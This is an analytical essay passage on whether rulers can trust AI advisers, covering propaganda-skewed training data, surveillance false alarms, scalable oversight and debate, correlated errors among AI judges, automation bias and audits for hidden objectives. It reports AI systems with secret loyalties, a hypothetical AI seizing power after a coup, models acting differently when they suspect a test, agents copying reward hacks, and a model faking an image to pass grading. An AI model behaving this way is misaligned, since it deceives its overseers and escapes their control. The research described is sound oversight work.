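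Yang's experiment tested a system that censors posts. An AI adviser trained on much of the world's text wouldn't depend on Weibo for chemistry or military history, but it would be weaker on what the ruler's own subjects think, and on politics in a language whose internet he controls. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, points out that Baidu Baike, the encyclopedia that the Chinese government backs, has over 27 million entries, while Chinese-language Wikipedia has 1.3 million. When someone asked ChatGPT why Mao Zedong was a great leader, the answer was more favorable in Chinese than in English. A later study that Yang co-led found that even small additions to the training data can shift a model's answers to political questions, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say*. An autocrat who asks an AI what people think of his government could therefore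 get an answer that repeats his own propaganda.

The reports that officials send upwards may be worse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that local officials hide incidents when the leadership demands stability and exaggerate threats when it demands vigilance. They may also misuse the system itself. During a banking scandal in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anyone in Beijing who relied on those codes would have mistaken a bank run for a health risk.

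A second expert reading the AI's report in the capital wouldn't notice this either, because the report might follow from the data. The ruler would need someone to go to Henan and ask. China does have a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres and community police stations, which PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes as supporting the government's control. No AI has yet replaced these human sources of information, but few of them are checkers in the verification argument's sense, and they have the same reasons as other officials to report good news. Cameras and sensors might eventually do some of their work.

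### Ten threats in a million people

An autocrat might also use AI to search the population for enemies. The system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies sending the police. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, who come to resent the government, while a high one misses real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

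When real threats are rare, even an accurate system can raise far more false alarms than correct ones. In one example, a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If that means it is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else, it flags about ten threats (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and about 10,000 innocent people (0.01 × 999,990), so only about one in a thousand of the people it flags is a threat.

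Human reviewers could clear many of the innocent people flagged by AI before the police act. This is the closest the literature on autocracy comes to describing a need for checkers, but Anastasopoulos and Lian also regard review as a bottleneck. Alerts pile up while analysts work through them, and the government loses the speed and scale that made AI attractive. It might hire enough reviewers to keep up, or it might let the police arrest everyone flagged.

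Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI won't remove the dilemma and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This goes too far, because the number of false alarms depends directly on the error rate:

| Accuracy for both groups | Threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 10 | About 10,000 | 0.1% |
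| 99.9% | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |
| 99.99% | About 10 | About 100 | 9% |
| 99.999% | About 10 | About 10 | 50% |

At 99.99%, one police unit could investigate everyone on the list. Someone would still have to choose a threshold, but the choice would no longer be very hard.

It isn't clear that any system can be that accurate. Someone who has told nobody about a plan may leave no trace of it in the data, however good the AI is. People who know what the system monitors will also evade it by leaving their phones at home or talking in person. And a ruler would struggle to measure such high accuracy with so few known threats to test the system on, just as he would with his 200 generals. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument from these difficulties is stronger than their argument from the arithmetic. They also accept that AI works much better when the police already have a suspect and only need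 to find him.

Their main historical case is China's "zero-Covid" policy. Colour-coded health codes confined people to their homes, sometimes wrongly, and the government abruptly lifted most restrictions after protests in several cities in November 2022. But the protesters were angry about the lockdowns as a whole, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm the false alarms did. Other evidence from China suggests that imperfect AI can serve a government well. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that officials bought more of it after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. In a different study with the same main title, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found a notable gap between the decisions of human censors and an automated system. The system was still useful, mostly for profiling users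 and sorting information on a large scale.

AI can help a ruler by seeming more accurate than it is. People who believe that surveillance cameras see everything will censor themselves whether or not anyone is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate at any time. They warn that the bluff can stop working once people see the system fail. Until then, the ruler benefits even from a system that is often wrong, and he could lose that benefit by publicly correcting its errors.

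### An adviser that serves someone else

An AI that is secretly loyal to someone other than the ruler is more dangerous than one that makes unintended errors, because it can save its bad advice for when it will do the most damage. It could be loyal to its developer, a foreign government or an official with access to the training process.

A minister who plans a coup usually has to recruit accomplices, any of whom might talk, and the ruler can have other ministers watch him. But if one AI model runs the treasury, the police and the army's supply system, its copies could all have the same hidden loyalty without anyone recruiting them.

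Premise 1 is strongest when the risk is secret loyalty. The harsh ruler in the model of Gehlbach and colleagues doesn't need accurate news about public opinion, because his security forces will protect him anyway. But he still needs to know whom those forces obey. Secret loyalty also threatens elected governments, and a company head whose AI secretly favours a competitor could lose the company.

Some of the people with the most to lose are the least able to check the AI. Lukas Finnveden, a co-author of Forethought's report on coups and an analyst at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that someone who tries to seize power with AI has to trust it and can't easily use humans to control it, because most humans oppose the plan. An honest engineer who inspected the system for hidden loyalties might discover the coup instead. The plotter could rely on a few accomplices with the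 right skills, but each of them could betray him.

Finnveden infers that such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems to seize power for themselves, so if they handed power back to the plotter anyway, that would be evidence that they were obedient. Another commenter objected that disloyal systems might keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful to them, and Finnveden partly accepted this. A new dictator may be less careful, because his AI has just brought him to power and many of the people qualified to check it would have tried to stop him.

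### Rulers who prefer not to know

Rulers may not want anyone to check the advice they get, even when bad advice could do them great harm. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators need to know their subjects' changing needs, yet almost always end up in an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal but incompetent subordinates. A capable adviser can also be a strong rival. Stalin's support for Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, shows that a dictator can tolerate very bad science from someone loyal.

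If a ruler believes that his AI is both competent and loyal, he no longer has to put up with clever subordinates to get good advice. Checking the AI would mean bringing them back, so he would have to weigh the risk that the AI is disloyal against the risk that the checkers are. A ruler who has survived several plots by people, but has never faced one by an AI, might well worry more about the checkers.

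The dictator's dilemma also applies to the checkers. If an AI predicts that an autocrat's planned invasion of a neighbour will succeed, and he welcomes the prediction, a checker who finds a mistake in the analysis must contradict both the AI and the ruler. A frightened checker may approve the analysis anyway. An elected leader's checkers risk less, since the law may protect their jobs and they can take their findings to parliament or the press. The autocrat could promise never to punish bad news, but that would help only if his checkers believed him.

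Sycophancy makes a ruler less likely to ask skilled people to check the AI's advice. Participants in Cheng's study became more confident after talking to an AI that agreed with them, and they wanted to keep using it. If rulers react the same way, those with the most flattering AI will see the least need to have it checked. Rulers are more likely to want checkers after a serious mistake, or if they suspect that someone else controls the AI.

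## Whether AI systems can check one another

The defence minister who doubts his AI's ranking of radar bids could ask another AI to check it. If such checks work, premise 2 of the verification argument is false even for decisions like the treaty, where a ruler has neither a proof nor a track record. The ruler would then need few or no human checkers.

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods that use AI help to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. A ruler could replace human checkers with AI in three main ways:

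- He could put the same question to models from rival companies and follow the majority.
- He could have two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who might be a person or another AI.
- He could have a weaker model that he trusts review the work of a stronger one that he doesn't.

Companies already use AI systems to do some of this checking. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one advanced AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

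### When a second checker adds little

Suppose that two AI checkers each miss 10% of the errors in the minister's rankings. If their misses are independent, both of them miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But the checkers may have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so that one does not catch the other's. If each checker misses a share p of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then the share that both miss is

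p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second checker catches fewer than half of the errors the first one missed, though the minister might have expected it to catch nine-tenths.

Suppose a human checker missed 30% of errors, three times as many as the AI, but her mistakes were unrelated to the AI's. Together they would leave only 3% of errors uncaught. She would be a better second checker than another AI as long as she missed fewer than 55% of errors, because the second AI misses 55% of the errors that the first has missed. Human checkers could therefore be worth having even if AI were much better at the work, provided that people and AI miss different errors.

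Adding more AI checkers doesn't solve the problem if they tend to make the same errors. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, a panel of n checkers carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.5, a panel of any size carries less information than two independent checkers.

### How alike the mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how much more the mistakes of models from different developers overlapped within each group than chance would produce. The overlap was larger among the more accurate models. They also found that AI judges give better marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. For example, one large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller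 Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from a Llama model that was in fact more accurate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for over 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of that gap must come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. But here too the more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

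For a ruler who wants a panel, the performance of the panel as a whole matters more. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time. The "correct" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and those people disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of these errors were probably defensible readings. Still, Kohli's comparable figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, so people's mistakes were much less alike than the models'.

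In the newest measurement, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from three rival companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) to pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, so a minister would gain very little by asking all three instead of one.

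This correlation may be somewhat too high. If a few of the reference answers are wrong, accurate models will all appear to fail on them. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by randomly altering up to 10% of the reference answers, and the correlation hardly changed. But they used weaker models, which make many mistakes of their own. Among models that are wrong only 8% of the time, a few bad reference answers could account for a good part of the apparent errors.

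A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a lawyer who could recognise the correct answer would have been very useful, though a system that looked up the statute might have done as well.

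Weaker models make more mistakes, but different ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between advanced models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When two judges have different error rates p₁ and p₂, they are both wrong in a share p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) of cases. Putting in the average accuracies from their experiment gives a rough comparison for a ruler whose first checker is an advanced model that is wrong 8% of the time:

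| Second checker | Its error rate | Correlation with the first | Both wrong | The two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another advanced model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 6% |
| A small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 35% |

The small model would leave fewer errors unnoticed, even though it would be wrong a third of the time. But the two checkers would give different answers in about a third of cases, and a person or another system would have to decide which was right. If people did this, using a trusted weak model would create some work for human checkers as well as replace some.

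AI systems that work together may also copy bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents that rarely cheated on programming tasks when working alone often did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, in many cases even when an AI reviewer had rejected it. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, never copied the cheat.

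### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a form of oversight in 2018. They hoped that it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. A typical debate goes like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems, often copies of one model, get a question and opposite answers to defend. One might argue that the top-ranked radar is the best bid and the other that it isn't.
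2. Each writes an argument without seeing the other's.
3. In later rounds, each reads what the other wrote and replies.
4. A judge who is less capable than the debaters reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. If a developer is using the debate for training, the winner gets a reward. Over many debates, the systems get better at whatever persuades the judge.

The judge may not have to follow the whole argument. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a form of cross-examination in which one debater sets out a long calculation step by step, the other can interrupt at a step it disputes, and the judge settles only that step. If the debaters disagree about a radar's range, the judge might only have to check one line about the transmitter's power. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that a judge can decide complex questions after inspecting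 very little of a debate. This approach suits a question about a radar's range better than one about a treaty, because two debaters could agree on every fact about the treaty and still disagree about how to weigh trade against security.

### What debate experiments have found

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed early results on debate. In 2022, short debates about a story did not make judges more accurate. Debate helped in experiments in 2023 and 2024 where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. A minister who has no time to read thousands of pages of bids is more like the judge who couldn't see the text, so debate might help him partly by pointing him to the right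 pages.

Carro and colleagues then tested non-experts on ten little-known topics in science and technology. About half began with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer instead, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups did better than individuals after a debate. When participants' votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

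Debate helped AI judges less reliably. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

This is not a strong reason to employ human judges, because both of the larger models were far more accurate before reading any debate than the people were after reading one. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers made sure that many of the people started out misinformed. Even so, a ruler would get little from laypeople who score 58% when guessing would score 50%. Trained checkers might do much better, but the experiment didn't include any.

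Debaters can also exploit the weaknesses of human judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one side used a technique, such as verbosity, that plays on a cognitive bias. Judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases, and they alluded to the bias in only 13 of 194 written explanations. In the eight cases where judges decided by looking for inconsistencies, they sided with the debater using the technique only twice. This hints that training judges could help, but eight cases are too few to show it.

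*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests when debate helps an AI judge. A strong model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the verdicts in three of five pairings of models, compared with letting the solver argue its own case unopposed. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. These judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Five pairings are not many, but the result is useful to a ruler because almost all of the benefit came from a single critique, which takes little computation.

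Debate may matter more while a developer is still training a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. When the training simply rewarded solutions that the judge accepted, the judge's marks kept rising while the real accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that looked right. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while training on the correct answers instead gave 77.3%.

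The critic helped only because Kenton and colleagues restricted it to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers could discover this problem because they were using mathematics questions, which have right answers to check the judge's decisions against. If a government trained an AI to advise on treaties in the same way, nobody could easily tell whether the judge was rewarding good advice or long objections.

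### Cheap checks and false confidence

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AI to check AI creates false confidence. In their model, the cost of a check is the lower of two figures: the cost of an expert's time, and the cost of an AI check, ξ/K, where K is computing power and ξ is a constant. As computing power grows, AI checks become almost free, so people use them for more and more work, and the share of work that counts as verified looks reassuring. But if the checking system fails in the same ways as the system it checks, much of that work may be bad. The model represents this danger by multiplying the rate at which AI drifts away from what people intend by a factor "much greater than 1".

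Catalini and colleagues assume a value for this factor rather than measuring it. Hossain and colleagues' figure of 7.7 is evidence for the shared failures, but it can't supply that value because it measures how often judges are wrong together, not how fast AI systems drift.

A checker with correlated errors is also better than no checker, if the ruler knows its limits. In the first example, the second AI still reduced the missed errors from 10% to 5.5%. The harm comes if the minister believes the figure is 1% and therefore dismisses his engineers or skips testing a radar network before ordering it.

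The falling cost of AI checks helps a ruler who wants to do without people. Buying more copies of the same opinion gains him little, since with a correlation of 0.56 even an unlimited panel is worth fewer than two independent judges, but he can pay for different kinds of check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the particular claims that would change the decision, such as by running the relevant test on a program or finding the primary source behind a factual statement. An AI could check the radar bids this way by recalculating every range and comparing every price with the supplier's own documents.

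The ruler could also look for models that make different mistakes, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges checked labels for online shopping. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from using models from different companies. The correlation was 0.42 between advanced models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's models.

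Variety seems to help when AI judges discuss a case. Carro and colleagues found that panels of seven judges drawn from five different models improved from 58% to 64% by deliberating, while seven copies of one model got slightly worse. Among the copies, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, while in the mixed panels they corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Companies had built these models to sell, not to disagree usefully, and a government that wanted more varied checkers could pay someone to train them.

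Rival models may also be better at catching disloyalty than at catching honest mistakes. Two models can misread a law in the same way because they learned from similar text, but two competing companies are unlikely to favour the same radar supplier. If one company's model tilts the ranking towards its developer's partner, a competitor's model might well expose it. None of the studies above tested this, because they all measured ordinary errors. Checking with rival models would probably help an elected government that buys from several companies more than an autocrat who has put all AI development under one trusted official, because that official could give every model the same secret loyalty.

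### Who vouches for the first checker

If a second AI checks the first, the ruler needs a reason to trust the second. He could have a third check the second, but he has to stop somewhere. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that perfect agreement among judges shows only that the verdict is stable, and that knowing whether it is correct requires evidence from outside the vote.

For some questions, this evidence comes from observed outcomes. A ruler can score AI forecasters against the actual harvest without asking an agronomist to vouch for them. For the treaty, the only outside evidence he can get in time is human judgement. He might hope to need it just once. Kenton and colleagues think it would be natural for AI developers to use each generation of models as judges to train the next. If experts examined the first model thoroughly and approved it, their approval might extend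 to its successors.

But flaws can enter at every step. If each new generation had a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that its judge missed, the chance of ten generations passing without such a flaw would be about 90%. If the risk were 5% per generation, that chance would be about 60%. Nobody knows the real percentage, and it may not stay constant. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and co-authors, which found that all four kinds of oversight it tested worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

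Even the first approval is hard to give. The AI Security Institute found that a recent model very often considered that it might be in an alignment test. Experts who rely on such tests could therefore approve a model that behaves differently when it believes the situation is real.

A single approval therefore looks risky, and much of the research on AI judges assumes that people will keep supplying some of the answers. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. One of their tests used 100 human-labelled examples for each new application. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and co-authors that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting for the judge's bias can at best halve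 the number of human-labelled answers needed to evaluate the model.

In their model, Catalini and colleagues also assume that alignment decays without continuing human effort, but they don't derive this from evidence. The theory of debate, too, ultimately relies on human judgement, but the aim is to use very little of it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) represents human judgement as an "oracle" that the debaters and the judge can consult, and looks for ways to answer hard questions with as few consultations as possible.

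Premise 2 therefore seems to hold for questions like the treaty, but in a weaker form than the verification argument needs. People would have to supply trusted examples and settle some of the disputes, and keep doing so as the models and the questions changed. AI could plausibly do most of the other checking. A small team could produce a hundred examples for each application. An autocrat who distrusts experts could provide some of them himself, since he knows better than anyone what he wants from the treaty, but he would still need an engineer to tell him whether the AI has the radar's range right.

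## Whether trained people catch AI errors

An engineer can warn the minister about a wrong radar range only if she notices it. Premise 3 of the verification argument assumes that trained people notice such mistakes. The main reason to doubt this is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly.

### What people do when the machine is wrong

Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant errors in the advice and count how many doctors miss. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans after seeing suggestions they were told came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct on only 20% of scans and the most experienced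 on 46%. The groups were small, so these figures are rough.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how biased AI advice affected 457 hospital clinicians diagnosing patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points when they had advice from a model with a consistent bias, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which should have revealed the bias, but their accuracy still fell by 9 points.

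People trained to use AI still seem to miss some of its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received ChatGPT's advice with errors inserted in half of the cases scored 73%, while those who received it without the inserted errors scored 85%.

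In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used AI advice in an aircraft-identification task. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly wary of its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officials are similar, giving a ministry's staff a short introduction to AI could make them worse at checking it.

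Not every study finds the bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the largest with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. Some apparent trust in machines may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. This doesn't help the ruler much, because a checker who defers to humans and machines alike will still miss the AI's errors.

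### Teams that do worse than the machine alone

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when to overrule the AI. The pooled experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used systems far weaker than today's. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks,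 and on those tasks a team is more likely to do worse than the AI alone, as it did with the hotel reviews.

*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, examined nearly 1,900 bail cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly chosen set of these cases, the judge saw a recommendation from an older algorithm. Seeing it didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge.

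People can also trust AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight and treated it as separate evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that a hospital should usually give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

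These studies mostly measure whether a person with AI gives better answers. But rulers who hire checkers want to know which of the AI's answers to doubt, and a checker who is worse than the AI overall can sometimes tell them.

### Better than the AI, or only different from it

Suppose the engineer and the AI each answer the same yes-or-no questions about the radar bids. She is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. The table shows what happens as the AI improves:

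| AI's accuracy | The two disagree | AI is wrong when they disagree | Both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 4% |
| 95% | 23% | 17% | 1% |
| 99% | 21% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 20% | 0.4% | 0.02% |

An engineer who is wrong more often than an AI can still help a minister catch most of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the engineer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the minister always follows the engineer, he will be wrong 20% of the time. If he instead investigates whenever the two disagree, and the investigation always finds the truth, he will be wrong only on the 1% of questions that both get wrong, which removes four-fifths of the AI's errors.

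Even an independent checker adds information only if she disagrees with the AI more often when it is wrong than when it is right. When the engineer disagrees, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 5% to 17%. A coin toss is also independent of the AI, but a toss that contradicts the AI leaves that chance at 5%.

Automation bias reduces this benefit. If the engineer sees the AI's answer first and goes along with it in half of the cases where she would have disagreed, unnoticed errors rise from 1% of all questions to 3%. One remedy is for her to record her own answer before seeing the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded their own view first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Keeping a checker independent therefore produces more false alarms to investigate.

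Those false alarms become the main cost as AI improves. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time, only about one disagreement in 250 exposes an AI error. A government might pay for 250 investigations to prevent one mistake in its missile software, but not to prevent one in an order for office chairs.

### Work that people still judge better

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, such as floor plans and animations, and human evaluators decide whether a paying client would accept the result. In an attempt to replace the evaluators with AI, the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its actual 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge had to inspect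 the model in the right software, which AI agents were bad at operating. People may lose this advantage as agents improve. The AI judge still ranked the competing AI models correctly, so a buyer who only wanted to choose between them would not have needed human evaluators.

In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the models, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for its employees. A ministry that bought the AI with the best benchmark scores could therefore still get work it wouldn't accept from its own staff.

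Epoch AI was judging work against a standard it had set itself, an advantage that a ruler's checkers might lack. But ordinary users can also notice when an output doesn't serve their purpose. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will like. At Every, a 30-person company, nobody who tried the model switched back to it.

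### Judging ideas before anyone has tried them

People have to judge a research proposal, like a treaty, before they know how it will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI judges research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Models then had to predict which proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

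Other leading models scored lower. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

The human figure depends on which preferences are counted. Before their discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about after discussion, and to 77% when they also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale. A ruler who asks two experts about an ordinary proposal should expect much less agreement. The test may also understate what both people and AI can do. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that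 Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search.

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the researchers' favourites were better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) instead scored judgement by results. It gave 24 experts and 20 AI models eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The experts and models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human attempts to reach the same scores, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The size of its advantage in computing time is very uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15-fold to 4.37-fold.

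GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken the lead on TasteVal, though thezvi warns that leaked material may have helped it and mentions criticism of the benchmark.

AI did even better against people in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small models that had a fault such as deception or sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, checked its score and tried again. 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

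Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't see their scores and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, so it includes some luck. But the agents did no better in thirty runs that started from one of the researchers' ideas than in thirty where they chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues suggest that people could choose the measurements, AI could search for methods that score well on them, and people could then refine the best ones. Machines would do most of the detailed checking. In this experiment, AI monitors read the agents' code for cheating, and separate software scored the retrained models.

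AI did better than people in the two studies that scored results within hours or days, and worse on TASTE, where the answer key was what people preferred. The researchers may have had insight into which projects would succeed, or they may just have shared tastes that AI lacks. A ruler would need to know which is true before hiring such people to judge a treaty. If he only wants to know what a group of people would prefer, he can ask them without hiring experts.

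### Finding a hidden aim

None of these studies shows whether people can catch an AI that serves someone else. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the scoring system used in its training, then gave four teams three days to find that aim. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed.

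This is probably the best evidence for premise 3 on loyalty, although the teams knew there was something to find. It also suggests that a ruler's checkers need access as well as skill. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company may be unable to get that access, however good its experts are.

AI may also be able to do this job. In July 2025 Anthropic reported in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* that an AI agent found the same hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when it combined the findings of many parallel investigations. The agent ran on models much weaker than today's.

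### What a checker needs

A person can add information that the AI doesn't have. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made better diagnoses when they could see the patient's history, which the AI lacked. An official who has visited the radar site may know that a hill blocks the view to the north. But once she writes this down, the AI can use it too, so she keeps her advantage only as long as she keeps learning things that nobody has written down.

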